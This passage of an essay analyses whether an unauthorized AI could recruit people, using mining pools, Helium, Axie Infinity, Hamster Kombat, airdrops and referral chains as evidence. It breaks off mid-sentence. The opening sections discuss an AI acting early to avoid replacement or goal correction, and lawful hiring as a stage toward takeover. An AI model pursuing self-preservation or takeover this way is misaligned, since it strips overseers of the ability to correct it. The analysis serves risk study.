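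Timing can weaken the case for lawful hiring. An AI with an advantage today may expect to lose it, because its developers might replace it or find a way to correct its goals. It would then have a reason to act soon, and it may have no lawful way to turn a temporary advantage into lasting security. An AI that became very rich would have to worry that governments would tax or confiscate its wealth, and might want a way to prevent that. People can't count on a generous deal, because an AI that cares only about its own goals would give up no more to keep the peace than it would lose by fighting, and that amount shrinks as the AI gets stronger.

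The argument also requires a lawful alternative. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett recommends creating one by giving AIs legal rights, so that they have less incentive to rebel or steal. Heaims mainly to benefit people, and secondarily to give AIs something they may deserve. *Against Coercion* would give an AI inalienable ownership of its own weights (the numbers learned in training that define the model) and of the computing power it needs to exist. Such rights could make a dangerous AI harder to switch off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to that worry by proposing due process for AIs, under which the authorities could still pause one temporarily, much as the police can detain a suspect.

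AIs don't have these rights now. An agent that earns money earns it for its principal, so it has no lawful income to spend on goals its principal doesn't share. Barnett's argument is therefore a better guide to how an AI with rights might behave than to what an unauthorized agent would do this year.

### Lawful hiring can also make people dependent

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), Barnett describes a "peaceful disempowerment", in which people lose much of their share of the world's wealth, prestige and decision-making authority, but AIs neither attack them nor steal from them. Barnett regards this as compatible with cooperation between people and AIs, but someone worried about control may reasonably still see it as a takeover.

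An AI-run company could lawfully employ 2,000 of a town's 5,000 workers and pay them well, without anyone conspiring. If the company then asked the council for a new power line, or gave its staff work they found troubling, refusing could cost the town its main source of income. Towns with one large human-owned employer already have this problem, but an AI employer could be in the same position in thousands of towns at once.

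The employer depends on the workers too. As *Liberty by Design* points out, companies, governments and armies all fail today if the people in them leave, which gives ordinary people the final say. Automation removes that protection. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes how the powerful could have less incentive to care about people once machines do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply. Workers would thus have the most leverage over an AI employer while it still needed them, but that is also when good wages would give them the least reason to use that leverage.

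Lawful hiring could also be a stage in a takeover. If the AI later decided to attempt one, it would be useful to already control a company with its own buildings and 100,000 employees used to following instructions from an earpiece, even though none of them had agreed to help with a takeover.

### Six questions on which the views differ

The case for easy recruitment, as Karnofsky made it in Cold Takes, is that AIs could have so many copies and so much money that they would find the people they needed. Nobody on any side has answered all six questions below, so some of the predictions are inferences from the arguments.

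| Question | If recruiting is easy | If willing labor runs short | If an AI would hire lawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a payment rule organize people without a manager? | Yes, and an AI can do any managing that remains | Only for narrow tasks that a computer can check | Partly, but contracts and courts do much of the work |
| Can hype stand in for money? | Yes, at least until the AI has other income | It attracts sign-ups but few people who keep doing hard work | An AI that can earn money has little need for it |
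| Can recruitment spread by itself? | Yes, because recruits have reasons to bring in others | It stalls once the keenest people have joined | Hiring grows only as fast as the business |
| Can software direct and verify the work? | Yes, for most physical jobs | It lacks workers' unwritten knowledge, and people resent close control | Well enough for business, with legal remedies when work goes wrong |
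| Will people serve a hidden or harmful purpose and keep quiet? | Most never learn the purpose, and a few allies stay loyal for a reward | Too few will, and strange requests get noticed | Some will, but each is a risk that a sensible AI avoids |
| Can institutions stop it? | Not in time, because it looks like ordinary business | Often, because a large workforce is hard to hide | They can punish crime, which is why the AI obeys the law |

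Much of this can be tested without a powerful AI, because people have long used payment rules, hype and referral rewards to recruit one another. Barnett's view is harder to test. If an AI agent posts an honest job advertisement today, it may be doing so only because its principal told it to, so we learn little from it about what the agent would do if it chose for itself.

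## Mining pools: what a payment rule can organize without a manager

Bitcoin mining is the largest case of people working for a payment rule. Miners have no boss and no contract, but in October 2026 their machines together made more than a sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros) guesses a second, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026). Merkle was describing this system when he said that Bitcoin lives by paying people to keep it alive.

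Each guess is like a lottery entry. A miner gathers recent transactions into a block, adds an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a number that looks random. If that number is below the network's current target, the miner may add the block to the blockchain and collect the reward, a little over 3.1 bitcoin in November 2026. Otherwise, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. Nobody knows a shortcut, so a miner's chance of winning is proportional to its hash rate, the number of guesses its machines make per second. Anyone can check a winning entry by running the calculation once.

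The software adjusts the target so that some miner wins a block about every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. A miner with one millionth of the hash rate wins one block in a million on average, or about one every 19 years. Such a miner has a 37% chance of winning nothing in 19 years, and the expected wait after that is still 19 years.

### Why miners pool

In Bitcoin's early days, a hobbyist could hope to win bitcoin alone. Rosenfeld (2011), in *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems*, gives the example of Bob, whose machine makes a billion guesses a second. Bob would earn 0.595 bitcoin a day on average, but his chance of receiving anything on a given day was 1.18%, and the average wait was about three months. At the hash rate of October 2026, the average wait with the same machine would be roughly 19 million years.

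If a miner makes *h* guesses a second for *t* seconds, the average number of blocks found is λ = *ht* / (2³² × *D*), where *D* is the difficulty, a number that rises as the target gets harder to hit. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for rare independent events, so the standard deviation of the miner's income is 1/√λ times the average. For the miner with one millionth of the hash rate, λ is about 0.053 a year and the standard deviation is about 436% of average annual income.

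A mining pool with a fifth of the hash rate finds about 29 blocks a day, or 10,500 a year. If our miner joins it and takes a proportional cut of every reward, the yearly swing in income drops to about 1%. Average income doesn't rise, and the pool's fee lowers it slightly, so the miner in effect pays the pool for insurance against uneven income.

Miners value that insurance highly. Cong, He and Li (2019), in *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools*, considered a machine that earned $9.26 a day on average. To an ordinarily risk-averse miner, using it alone was worth the same as a guaranteed $4.00 a day, while using it in a large pool was worth almost the full $9.26. Pools had 5% of the hash rate in June 2011 and nearly all of it by late 2015. Some people still mine alone, and they had found 41 blocks in 2026 by November 28, according to EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks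 So Far in 2026* (2026). The whole network had added about 48,000 by then.

### Paying for near misses

A pool has to measure each member's work without being able to observe their machines, so it collects "shares", which are results that meet a much easier target than the real one. In Rosenfeld's version, about one guess in 4.3 billion produces a share, and one share in *D* is also a winning block. Pools can use harder shares to reduce the load on their servers. A miner can't produce shares without making the same guesses that might find a block. A miner who finds a block also can't keep the reward, because the block already names the pool as the payee and changing the name would invalidate the result.

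Cong and colleagues observe that counting shares lets a pool measure its members' effort to almost any desired accuracy, so shirking is not a concern. Very few employers can measure effort that accurately.

Dividing the money fairly turned out to be harder than measuring the work. The obvious rule is to split each block's reward in proportion to the shares that members have submitted since the pool's last block. The longer a round lasts, the more shares divide the same reward and the less each is worth. A miner can therefore gain by joining just after a block and leaving once the round has collected 43.5% of the shares that a block takes on average. Rosenfeld calculated that this "pool-hopping" could, in the worst case, cost members who stayed 43% of their income. Miners wrote software to automate the hopping.

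Two other rules remove most of this problem. Under pay-per-share, the operator pays a fixed amount for every share immediately, whether or not the pool finds a block. Under pay-per-last-N-shares, the pool ignores rounds and splits each reward among the most recent N shares. If N is the average number of shares per block, a share earns nothing 37% of the time, one payment 37% of the time, and two or more payments 26% of the time.

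| Rule | Who bears the luck | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Members | Join early in each round and leave when it runs long |
| Pay-per-share | The operator, who charges a higher fee for it | Submit ordinary shares but withhold winning blocks, so that the operator pays for nothing |
| Pay-per-last-N-shares | Members, though it evens out over time | Withhold winning blocks, at a cost to every member including the cheat |

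Pay-per-share is the payment rule closest to an hourly wage, and it requires an operator with savings. To keep the risk of bankruptcy below δ, an operator who charges a fee *f* on a block reward *B* needs a reserve of about *B* ln(1/δ) / (2*f*). With a 2% fee, a reward of 3.125 bitcoin and a one-in-a-thousand risk of bankruptcy, the reserve is about 540 bitcoin, or $32 million at late November 2026 prices. A recruiter without money could offer only a deal in which the workers carry the risk.

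The system's weak point is withholding, because the pool can confirm that a member made the guesses but can't easily tell whether the member handed over every winner. If a saboteur supplies 5% of the power in a pay-per-share pool with a 2% fee, the operator loses 3% of the fair value of every share and may eventually go bankrupt. The saboteur earns nothing extra, but Rosenfeld described a profitable version in which a miner holds back a winning block for a few minutes and meanwhile moves all its machines to the pool that is about to be paid. An operator can occasionally send out a puzzle with a known answer and see who fails to return it, though Rosenfeld thought this caught too few cheats and wrongly flagged some honest miners.

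*Measurement and Analysis of the Bitcoin Networks* (2019) cites a model by Schrijvers and colleagues in which the payment rule pay-per-last-N-shares gives members reason to report their results honestly. In 2018, about 70% of pools offered that rule or another that divided the rewards they actually won.

### Miners follow the money

Bitcoin attracts miners without advertising for them. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, its software checks how long those blocks took and adjusts the difficulty of mining to bring the average back to ten minutes per block. When miners leave, mining gets easier and those who stay earn more per machine. When the price of bitcoin rises, more machines join until competition eliminates the extra profit.

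This worked in both directions in 2026. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reported that difficulty fell by about a fifth between November 2025 and late July. Mining no longer paid well enough for many operators, and some were turning their power supplies over to AI data centers. One of them, Hut 8, had AI contracts worth $26.6 billion. The hash rate recovered in October, but difficulty dropped another 9.13% on November 14, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026). Belov's *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (2026) reported that by early December, a quadrillion guesses a second earned less than $20 a day. The miner with one millionth of the network has roughly that much computing power, and has to cover electricity out of those earnings.

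China's 2021 crackdown was a much harsher test. China's share of the world's hash rate was already shrinking before the crackdown (Rauchs, 2021), from as much as 75% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Fortune, 2021). Then the government began forcing miners out, and the global hash rate fell by 38% in June. It regained 20% in July and August (CoinDesk, 2021), while the US share rose from 16.8% in April to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%.

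If 38% of the machines stop at once, blocks take about 16 minutes each until the next difficulty adjustment. After that adjustment, each remaining machine earns about 61% more bitcoin than before the stoppage. The higher earnings gave miners elsewhere a good reason to plug in more machines, including ones shipped out of China. The hash rate was back at its old peak by the end of the year, without anyone having to plan the recovery.

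The Cambridge researchers estimated that China's share had fallen to effectively zero by that summer. But they located miners by IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), and PC Gamer's *China's illegal bitcoin miners go off-grid* noted that anyone still mining there would have been hiding theirs. Later Cambridge data showed China back at about a fifth of the world total by January 2022. So the ban sharply reduced mining in China but didn't end it, and it barely interrupted mining worldwide.

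A human workforce is unlikely to recover this way. A container of mining machines works as well in Texas as in Sichuan, but the people who ran it have homes and families, and may not have a visa.

### Managers came back anyway

The payment rule attracts mining machines, but it doesn't stop a few pool operators from controlling what those machines do. A pool's operator normally chooses which transactions go into its members' blocks. An operator with more than half of the hash rate could outpace all the other miners combined, and so could keep chosen transactions out of the record and reverse its own recent payments.

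In mid-2014 the pool GHash.io briefly passed 51% of Bitcoin's mining power. Nothing in Bitcoin's software prevented this. The immediate remedy was that some miners left in alarm and the pool, under public pressure, promised to stay below 40%. Pool operators had similarly repaired a split in the record a year earlier by talking in an online chat.

Cong and colleagues offer a more comforting explanation of why no pool has stayed on top. A miner can split its machines among several pools and get much the same insurance as from one giant pool. Large pools also tend to charge higher fees, which slows their growth. Pools' fees and growth from 2012 to 2018 fit this explanation. It implies that miners who care about fees can keep any one pool from taking over, even if they don't care about Bitcoin's health.

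Mining has since become more concentrated. The two largest pools had less than 30% of the hash rate between them in May 2017 but around half by April 2025, according to b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025). Several smaller pools also seemed to be passing on work from AntPool, the second largest, under their own names. Counting them with AntPool, six pools were producing more than 95% of blocks. D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, which counts each pool under the name it uses, found in June 2026 that the top three had 58%. Power may also be concentrated inside the pools. In *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools*, Romiti, Judmayer and colleagues (2019) traced the payouts of three of the four largest and found signs of centralization.

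Pool operators still have much less power than an employer, because miners can leave so easily. Binance's pool once had over 2% of the network. In the week before it closed in November 2026, it found one of about 925 blocks, according to CFi.CN's *币安比特币矿池一周仅挖出一个区块 即将停止运营* (2026), which noted that miners could switch pools without turning off their machines. Operators may also give up some control. Seven pools with nearly 75% of the hash rate agreed in May 2026 to adopt a standard that lets individual miners choose which transactions to include, according to cryptonewz's *Bitcoin mining pools with 75% of BTC hashrate join open standard* (2026).

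### Helium: paying people to put up hardware

Mining machines can sit wherever electricity is cheap. Helium used a token to try something harder, which was getting people to put equipment in particular places. From 2019 it paid its own token, HNT, to anyone who installed a hotspot, a small radio box that relays data from low-power devices such as pet trackers and soil sensors. Owners bought the box, usually for several hundred dollars, found a window or roof for it, and supplied power and internet access.

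The payment rule succeeded at recruiting people, who had set up close to a million hotspots by late 2022. It also helped direct where the hotspots went, because those in crowded areas earned less, which gave people a reason to choose empty ones.

Paying customers were much scarcer. In July 2022 the investor Liron Shapira pointed out that the network was taking in about $6,500 a month for carrying data, less than one cent per hotspot. Nearly all of the owners' income came from newly issued tokens. HNT peaked at over $50 in November 2021 and lost more than 90% of its value in the following year, and the owners' earnings fell with it.

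Checking the work was difficult as well, because no calculation can prove where a hotspot is. Under Helium's "proof of coverage" system, hotspots periodically sent out radio signals, and nearby hotspots earned tokens by reporting that they had heard them. Cheats entered false locations, or stacked a dozen hotspots in one room and claimed that they were spread across a city. The company behind Helium, now called Nova Labs, and community volunteers responded by keeping a list of suspected fakes and cutting off their rewards. Somebody therefore had to do a manager's job and decide which hotspots belonged on the list.

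Helium survived. It moved its token to the Solana blockchain in 2023 and shifted to mobile phone coverage, which people already pay for. In 2025 AT&T agreed to let its customers' phones connect through Helium's Wi-Fi hotspots. But the phone business needs different equipment, so most of the original boxes were of no use to it. Also in 2025, Nova Labs paid $200,000 to settle a US regulator's charge that it had misled investors about which large companies were using the network.

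Helium is still good evidence that the hope of making money can get hundreds of thousands of strangers to install equipment for a project they know only from the internet. Each of them contributed several hundred dollars and perhaps an afternoon. This suggests that an AI could recruit people to install radio equipment, but it is little evidence that they would do a hard job every day.

### Why mining was so easy to organize

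In *Bitcoin and the rise of decentralized autonomous organizations*, Hsieh, Vergne and colleagues regard Bitcoin as a new way to run an organization and compare it with a bank. A bank's managers divide up the work, assign it, set the pay and control who knows what. In Bitcoin, miners volunteer, the lottery picks who adds each block, the software pays the winner and everybody can read the same record. The main management left is changing the rules, with volunteer developers proposing changes and miners voting on them.

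One of their co-authors, Markus Reitzig, was less impressed. In a commentary published with the article, he argued that Bitcoin needs no managers because its task is so unusual. The work splits into interchangeable pieces, anyone can do any piece because no skill is involved, and it is obvious whom to pay. He expected few other products to meet all these conditions. Helium's experience supports him. It required only slightly more than mining does, a device that was really where its owner said it was, and that was enough to make human judgment necessary again.

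Quick checking matters more as the workforce grows. Suppose a person needs one minute to check a photograph of a building. A million photographs would then take about eight years of full-time work, while a computer can check a million shares in seconds. *Socially Optimal Mining Pools* (2017) suggests that its analysis of pools could apply to any search that depends on random trials and lets people demonstrate partial work, perhaps even drilling for oil. But somebody has to visit an oil well to confirm that it is dry, whereas a computer can verify a share from the submitted data alone.

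How easily workers can sell the reward also matters. A miner can sell bitcoin within minutes to people who have no interest in mining, and use the money to pay the electricity bill. A new token has no such buyers at first, and Helium's case shows what happens to workers when buyers leave.

Miners also have little need to trust anyone. They can check a pay-per-share pool's payments as they arrive and leave if one is short. A miner who adds a false transaction gets no reward because the other miners reject the block. An AI could presumably run a pool without its members noticing or caring, but it would only gain control of machines that do nothing except compute hashes.

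The main limit on the comparison with labor is that miners supply capital and electricity, and their own work is mostly buying machines, housing them somewhere cool and replacing the ones that break. By April 2018, Bitcoin mining used about as much energy as Switzerland, according to an estimate that Cong and colleagues cite. They argue that pools greatly increased energy use because cheap insurance encouraged miners to buy more machines and compete for the same rewards. The extra machines make the record harder to attack, but even ten times the hash rate would still yield about 144 blocks a day. Hiring more electricians, by contrast, would allow more buildings to be wired, provided that someone could find the electricians and inspect their work.

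## Token schemes: whether hype can stand in for wages

Unlike bitcoin, a new token has no ready buyers. A recruiter who pays workers in it has to keep finding buyers for as long as the work lasts.

Suppose a project pays 100,000 workers 50 tokens a day each, and the tokens trade at 10 cents, so each worker earns $5 a day. The tokens cost the project almost nothing, but the workers need money for rent. If they all sell their tokens as soon as they are paid, other people have to buy $500,000 worth a day, or about $180 million a year, to hold the price at 10 cents. If buyers spend only half that much, the price will drop to about 5 cents and each worker will earn $2.50 a day. To keep wages at $5, token buyers have to spend as much as the recruiter would have spent paying the workers in dollars.

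Hype lowers the bill, because people who expect a token to rise tend to keep it.

| Share of each day's pay that workers sell | New buying needed per day | New buying needed per year | Value of the tokens kept after a year, at the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $500,000 | $182.5 million | None |
| Half | $250,000 | $91 million | $91 million |
| A fifth | $100,000 | $36.5 million | $146 million |

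If *N* workers sell a fraction *s* of their token pay and buyers spend *B* dollars a day, the token can support a daily wage of roughly *B* / (*N* × *s*). With $100,000 of buying a day, 100,000 workers can earn $5 each as long as they sell only a fifth of their pay. If they get nervous and sell everything, the same buying supports a wage of only $1. Real prices vary much more than this formula suggests, because traders try to guess what other traders will do.

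The tokens the workers kept make things worse. After a year of selling a fifth of their pay, they hold tokens worth $146 million on paper. Buyers spending $100,000 a day would take four years to buy them all, even if the project stopped issuing new ones. Workers who hold their tokens are in effect lending most of their wages to a project that has no obligation to repay them.

### Axie Infinity

In 2021 a game called Axie Infinity did something very similar with about twenty times as many people. Players earned a token called SLP by winning battles between cartoon creatures called Axies, and they could sell the token for cash. Each player needed three Axies, which together cost more than $600 by August. Inside the game, SLP could only be used to breed more Axies, and the people who most wanted those were about to start playing, so players' income depended on newcomers' money.

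Recruitment was fast. Daily users rose from 30,000 in April 2021 to more than a million in August, according to Fortune (2021), and most of them were in developing countries that the pandemic had hit hard. One player had started on the day his employer ended his contract. About 55% of players were in the Philippines, where many of the people who most wanted the income could not afford $600.

Owners of spare Axies solved this by lending them out. The borrowers, called scholars, played with the Axies and gave the owners a share of their earnings. One lender, Yield Guild Games, had 8,000 scholars and about 60,000 people waiting to join, according to Inquirer Technology's *'Life-changing' or scam?*. Many of its players came from households living on less than $400 a month, and they were making around $200 a month from the game. The guild took 10% of their earnings, but other managers took 30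 to 50%. One of these managers had more than 100 scholars and made over $20,000 a month at the peak, Forkast reported. In a YouTube video that Vice quoted, another manager said of his scholars, "I employ them," and called Axie Infinity a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

The lending arrangements grew up among the players, and the managers found the workers, trained them and set their quotas. The game's developer, a Vietnamese studio called Sky Mavis, didn't have to set any of this up. This supports the view that recruitment would be easy, because if a token pays well enough, other people will do much of the recruiter's job in return for a cut.

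Playing was also clearly work. To collect a daily bonus, a player had to log in, win ten rounds against the computer and beat five other players. TheGamer, summarizing a Time report, described a scholar named Orias who cooked takoyaki (octopus dumplings) from 3 p.m. to midnight, then played for five or six hours and gave half the proceeds to a manager in Australia. A 2020–21 survey of players, cited in *Dressed to Gamble* (2024), found that some liked the company of other players but few enjoyed the game for its own sake. It also found that the daily quotas caused a lot of stress.

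They stayed anyway, as long as the money was good. Between 25 and 30% of new players were still there after 30 days, and nearly as many after 90. Stone, Doucet and colleagues, who analyzed the game in November 2021 for the games-research firm Naavik, called this "the retention rate of a job". They also calculated that players were creating 100 to 200 million SLP tokens a day, while breeders were using up 50 to 100 million. At 150 million a day and a price of 7.5 cents, the game was paying out about $11 million a day, or $5.60 for each of its two million daily players. Breeding then used about two-fifths of the new tokens, so somebody had to buy or hold the other 90 million, worth nearly $7 million, every day to keep the price from falling.

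Not enough people did. SLP had already dropped from a high of 30–35 cents to 5–10 cents, partly because most players were scholars, who sold their tokens as a day's wage and had no reason to breed Axies. Lower prices meant lower pay, so fewer people wanted to join. Breeders then sold fewer Axies and needed less SLP, so the price fell again.

Naavik traced the effect on earnings. In the best months of 2021, low-ranked players made more than $30 a day, and middling ones earned well above the average Philippine wage of about $41. By January 2022, even the most skilled were earning less than the minimum wage of $8.45. By the middle of that year, a top scholar whose manager took 30% was making 31 cents a day. Ordinary players also lost income because rewards depended on rank. As the weakest players quit, those just above them lost more battles, fell in the rankings and earned less, even though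 they had not got any worse at the game.

In February 2022, Sky Mavis tried to support the price of SLP by cutting the daily supply by 56%, having warned that the alternative was "total and permanent economic collapse", as FXStreet (2022) reported. But when an employer pays in tokens, reducing the supply also cuts wages. After a 56% cut, the price had to more than double for the average player to earn as much as before. The price kept falling, and by that spring the game was losing more than 250,000 daily users a month. In April 2023, Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, put the number of daily users at about 250,000, down from a peak of 2.7 million.

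Daily users had peaked in December 2021, and pay had collapsed, before two shocks hit in 2022. In March, North Korean hackers stole more than half a billion dollars from the network that the game ran on, and in May the whole cryptocurrency market crashed. This bad luck probably sped up a decline that was coming anyway. Sky Mavis removed the phrase "play-to-earn" from its website and other media, according to *Gaming and Blockchain* (2024).

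Players of similar games mostly did badly too. *NFT Games* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the trading records of 12 games and found that players who traded the games' digital items lost money on average in nine of them. Promotions increased trading in some games, but the effect soon wore off. In most of the games, the 50 largest accounts held more than a third of the items.

### Hamster Kombat

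Axie Infinity paid its players as they played. Hamster Kombat, a free game inside the messaging app Telegram, attracted a far larger audience but paid nothing for its first six months. It relied on the promise of an airdrop, a free distribution of tokens to people who sign up or complete set tasks.

Players tapped on a cartoon hamster to earn coins, which they spent on building up its pretend cryptocurrency exchange. The creators promised that a real token would follow. The game came out in March 2024, and by June its creators claimed 150 million daily users, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reported. They later claimed 300 million a month. These figures count accounts rather than people, but even if nine out of ten of the daily accounts had been fake, 15 million people would have been playing every day without pay.

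The players cared more about the promised airdrop than about the game. When the creators postponed it in August, active players fell from 155 million to 87 million in less than a week, according to Coinspeaker's *Hamster Kombat’s Player Base Crashes 44% in One Week* (2024). The token began trading on September 26 at about 1.1 cents. Most players earned only a single-digit sum for months of tapping, and many in Nigeria felt cheated, according to Protos' *Hamster Kombat loses nearly 260 million players in just three months*. By November, the token was worth about a quarter of a cent and the app's own statistics showed 40.9 million monthly players, according to ForkLog's *Hamster Kombat Loses Nearly 260 Million Players Post-Listing*.

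The creators also banned a reported 2.3 million users for cheating and confiscated 6.8 billion tokens from them. That is an average of nearly 3,000 tokens each, or about $33 at the opening price, several times what most players received. Cheating seems to have earned more than tapping, though the bans may have fallen mainly on the biggest accounts.

Other Telegram games copied the formula, and those still running have small audiences by comparison. *TENET*, an August 2026 study of Telegram app security, lists about a million monthly users for Duck My Duck, 443,000 for Blum and 96,000 for Yescoin. Even Duck My Duck's audience is only about a third of 1% of the monthly audience Hamster Kombat claimed at its peak.

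The first six months are the strongest evidence that an AI could gather a crowd this way, because hype replaced wages for at least tens of millions of people. But the work was easy enough to do with a thumb while waiting for a bus, and a delay of a few weeks drove away nearly half of the workforce.

### Who turns up for an airdrop

Airdrops by more serious projects have left better records, because anyone can follow the tokens on the blockchain. In *Airdrops*, Messias, Yaish and Livshits (2023) followed nine of them, which had between 516 and 583,137 recipients each. The share of tokens that recipients sent to an exchange in their first transfer ranged from 14% for the trading platform dYdX to 66% for Lido, a service that pays interest on cryptocurrency deposits. In eight of the nine airdrops, the typical recipient who moved the token did so only once.

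People who sell a free token may keep using the service, so the study looked more closely at Arbitrum, a network for making Ethereum transactions cheaper, which held its airdrop in March 2023. The number of accounts using Arbitrum each day stayed about 50% higher than before. But rival networks grew about as much without an airdrop, and the average Arbitrum account made at least a quarter fewer transactions than before. Some of the rivals' new users were probably hoping for the next airdrop, so the comparison may be a little unfair to Arbitrum. Even so, these figures offer little evidence that the airdrop brought in many lasting recruits.

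Many of the accounts also belonged to the same people. An airdrop usually limits how much one account can receive, so people can collect more by opening more accounts. In *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied cheats whom other users had reported to Hop and LayerZero, two projects that help people move tokens between blockchains. Hop had confirmed 150 groups of linked accounts, with 3,551 accounts in total, or about 24 per group. The LayerZero list had 198 groups and 7,681 accounts, or about 39 per group.

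There were fairly clear signs that each group had a single operator. In 61 of the Hop groups, one account had sent money to all the others. Hop's airdrop required at least two transfers adding up to $1,000 or more, and a cheat could qualify many accounts by passing the same money from one to the next. In about half of the groups, most accounts had taken part in such chains, with nearly identical sums moving on within 30 minutes. These transfers surged when rumors of an airdrop spread. Luo and colleagues estimated that if Hop hadn't disqualified the groups, many would have made a profit and others would have lost money.

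These numbers are a minimum because they include only people who got caught, and they don't show what share of all recipients were duplicates. Messias and colleagues describe one person who used more than 20,000 accounts, and a fake exchange built for the purpose, to try to qualify for an airdrop by the ZKsync network. If a fifth of the project's 100,000 workers were accounts that this person ran with a script, the person would collect $100,000 a day.

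As a defense against cheating, LayerZero let cheats who confessed keep 15% of their tokens. Other projects use services that score how likely an account is to belong to a real person, but a cheat who gets past one of these services can use the same accounts for several airdrops. Checking everyone's identity documents would be more effective, but an AI hiring without permission would struggle to get passports from 100,000 people.

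### What the labor was worth

Almost none of this work was useful to anyone outside the scheme. When an Axie player won a battle, the supply of SLP grew and another player lost. When an airdrop hunter sent the same $500 through 20 accounts, Hop's usage figures rose and the money ended up roughly where it began. If 100 million people tapped a hamster for ten minutes a day over 100 days, they spent about 1.7 billion hours, or roughly 800,000 years of full-time work.

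"Useless" is slightly too harsh, because an audience is worth something to advertisers, and people who post about a token help find its next buyers. In that sense, the workers were marketing the scheme that paid them. But this helps a recruiter only if publicity is the work it needs done.

A better objection is that the work was useless because the designers made it so, and the workers would have done something else if asked. A man who plays a card game until dawn after a nine-hour shift would presumably photograph buildings for the same money. I think this is right about the workers, and it is the strongest evidence here that recruitment would be easy. But the recruiter would have to check the work. Software can score a battle or a tap instantly and for free, while Helium's experience with its radio hotspots suggests that paying for anything in the physical world soon requires somebody to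 catch cheats. Useful work also usually has a customer, whose money could pay the wages without any hype. An AI that wanted buildings photographed for its own reasons would have no customer, so token buyers would have to cover the entire payroll.

Probably the best counterexample is Optimism, a competitor of Arbitrum. Besides giving tokens to users, it sets aside some of its revenue to reward projects that have already turned out to be successful, as Messias and colleagues describe. People build things first and get paid later, which gives them a reason to make something that others will use. This is much closer to buying real work. However, Optimism has revenue because its users pay transaction fees, and it needs some way of deciding which projects deserve the money. It also mainly attracts people who write software, the kind of labor that a capable AI would have least need to hire. (Arbitrum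 had a lasting success of its own, in that the value of the assets people kept on its network rose by more than 50% after the airdrop and stayed up. But those people were contributing savings rather than labor.)

A recruiter could also use hype to raise ordinary money and then pay ordinary wages. Sky Mavis raised $159.5 million from investors in 2021, enough to pay 100,000 workers $5 a day for more than ten months, whatever happened to the price of a token. Its stockpile of a second Axie token was a much less reliable source of funds. The stockpile was worth $2.4 billion on paper in November 2021 but lost 81% of its value in seven months, and Naavik doubted that the company could have sold it regularly without crashing the price. An AI agent that created a popular token would have the same reason to sell early, while people still wanted it. An agent acting without permission would lack the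 named founders and working game that Sky Mavis could show investors, although tokens attached to AI characters have sold with less to show buyers.

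## Referral chains and multi-level marketing: how recruitment spreads and stalls

A recruiter that can't afford advertising can rely on its recruits to bring in others. In the photography example, the chain reached 1,093 people in six rounds, but only because nobody declined and everybody could find three people who hadn't already joined. A real chain's growth rate depends on R, the average number of new people each recruit brings in.

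### The arithmetic of a chain

If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before and the chain dies out. One starter brings in R people on average, those people bring in R² between them, and so on. Counting the starter, the total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

If each person recruits 0.9 others on average (R = 0.9), 100 starters bring in 90 people, who bring in 81, who bring in about 73, and the chain ends at around 1,000 people, including the starters.

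| R | People per starter | Starters needed for 1,000 people | Starters needed for 30 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.35 | 740 | 22 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 500 | 15 million |
| 0.8 | 5 | 200 | 6 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 3 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 300,000 |

When R is below 1, referrals add to the recruits that advertising brings in but don't replace advertising. A recruiter who wants 1,000 people can start with a few hundred, but one who needs the tens of millions that Lee has in mind must first find millions some other way. Small increases in R matter a great deal when it is already close to 1. If an AI helped its recruits write better invitations and R rose from 0.8 to 0.9, its workforce would double, and a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 would multiply it by ten.

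If participants recruit more than one person each on average, the chain grows until it runs short of people, which can happen quickly. If everyone in a scheme has to recruit six others, the founder recruits six people, they recruit 36, and the eleventh level would need about 363 million, more than the population of the United States. Whenever the recruiting stops, about five in six participants are on the bottom level with nobody below them. Hard work can't change this proportion, because a participant who finds six recruits moves off the bottom level by putting six other people there.

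Most chains slow down well before they have signed up everyone who might join. If a million people would say yes when asked, and each recruit asks two of them at random, nearly every invitation succeeds at first, so R is about 2. Once half of the million have joined, half of the invitations go to people who are already in, R has fallen to 1, and the rounds start to shrink. The standard epidemic model has the same structure, and in it the chain ends after reaching about 80% of the million (the final share *z* solves *z* = 1 − e^(−2*z*)). A real chain would probably stall sooner, because friends tend to know the same people.

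R also depends on how long people stay, so a scheme that loses recruits quickly has trouble spreading through referrals. A recruit who brings in one person every six months has an R of 2 if they stay for a year, but only 0.5 if they quit after three months.

### The red balloon contest

In December 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, put ten red weather balloons in undisclosed places around the continental United States and offered a prize to the first team to locate them all. An intelligence analyst had called the task impossible by conventional methods. About 4,000 teams entered, and a team from MIT won in 8 hours and 52 minutes. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) reports that the MIT team had recruited almost 4,400 people in the 36 hours before the balloons went up.

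MIT used a recursive incentive, which pays whoever does a task, whoever invited that person, and so on up the chain. The finder of a balloon got $2,000, the person who invited the finder got $1,000, that person's inviter got $500, and the payments kept halving from there. A chain of *r* people cost $4,000 × (1 − 1/2^*r*), so the total for each balloon stayed under $4,000 however long the chain was.

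With an ordinary reward, people have a reason to keep quiet, because every friend they tell becomes a rival. Pickard and colleagues show how MIT's rule changes this with an example of three people who are equally likely to find a balloon, two of whom have a friend they could invite. Applying MIT's $2,000 reward to their example gives these expected earnings:

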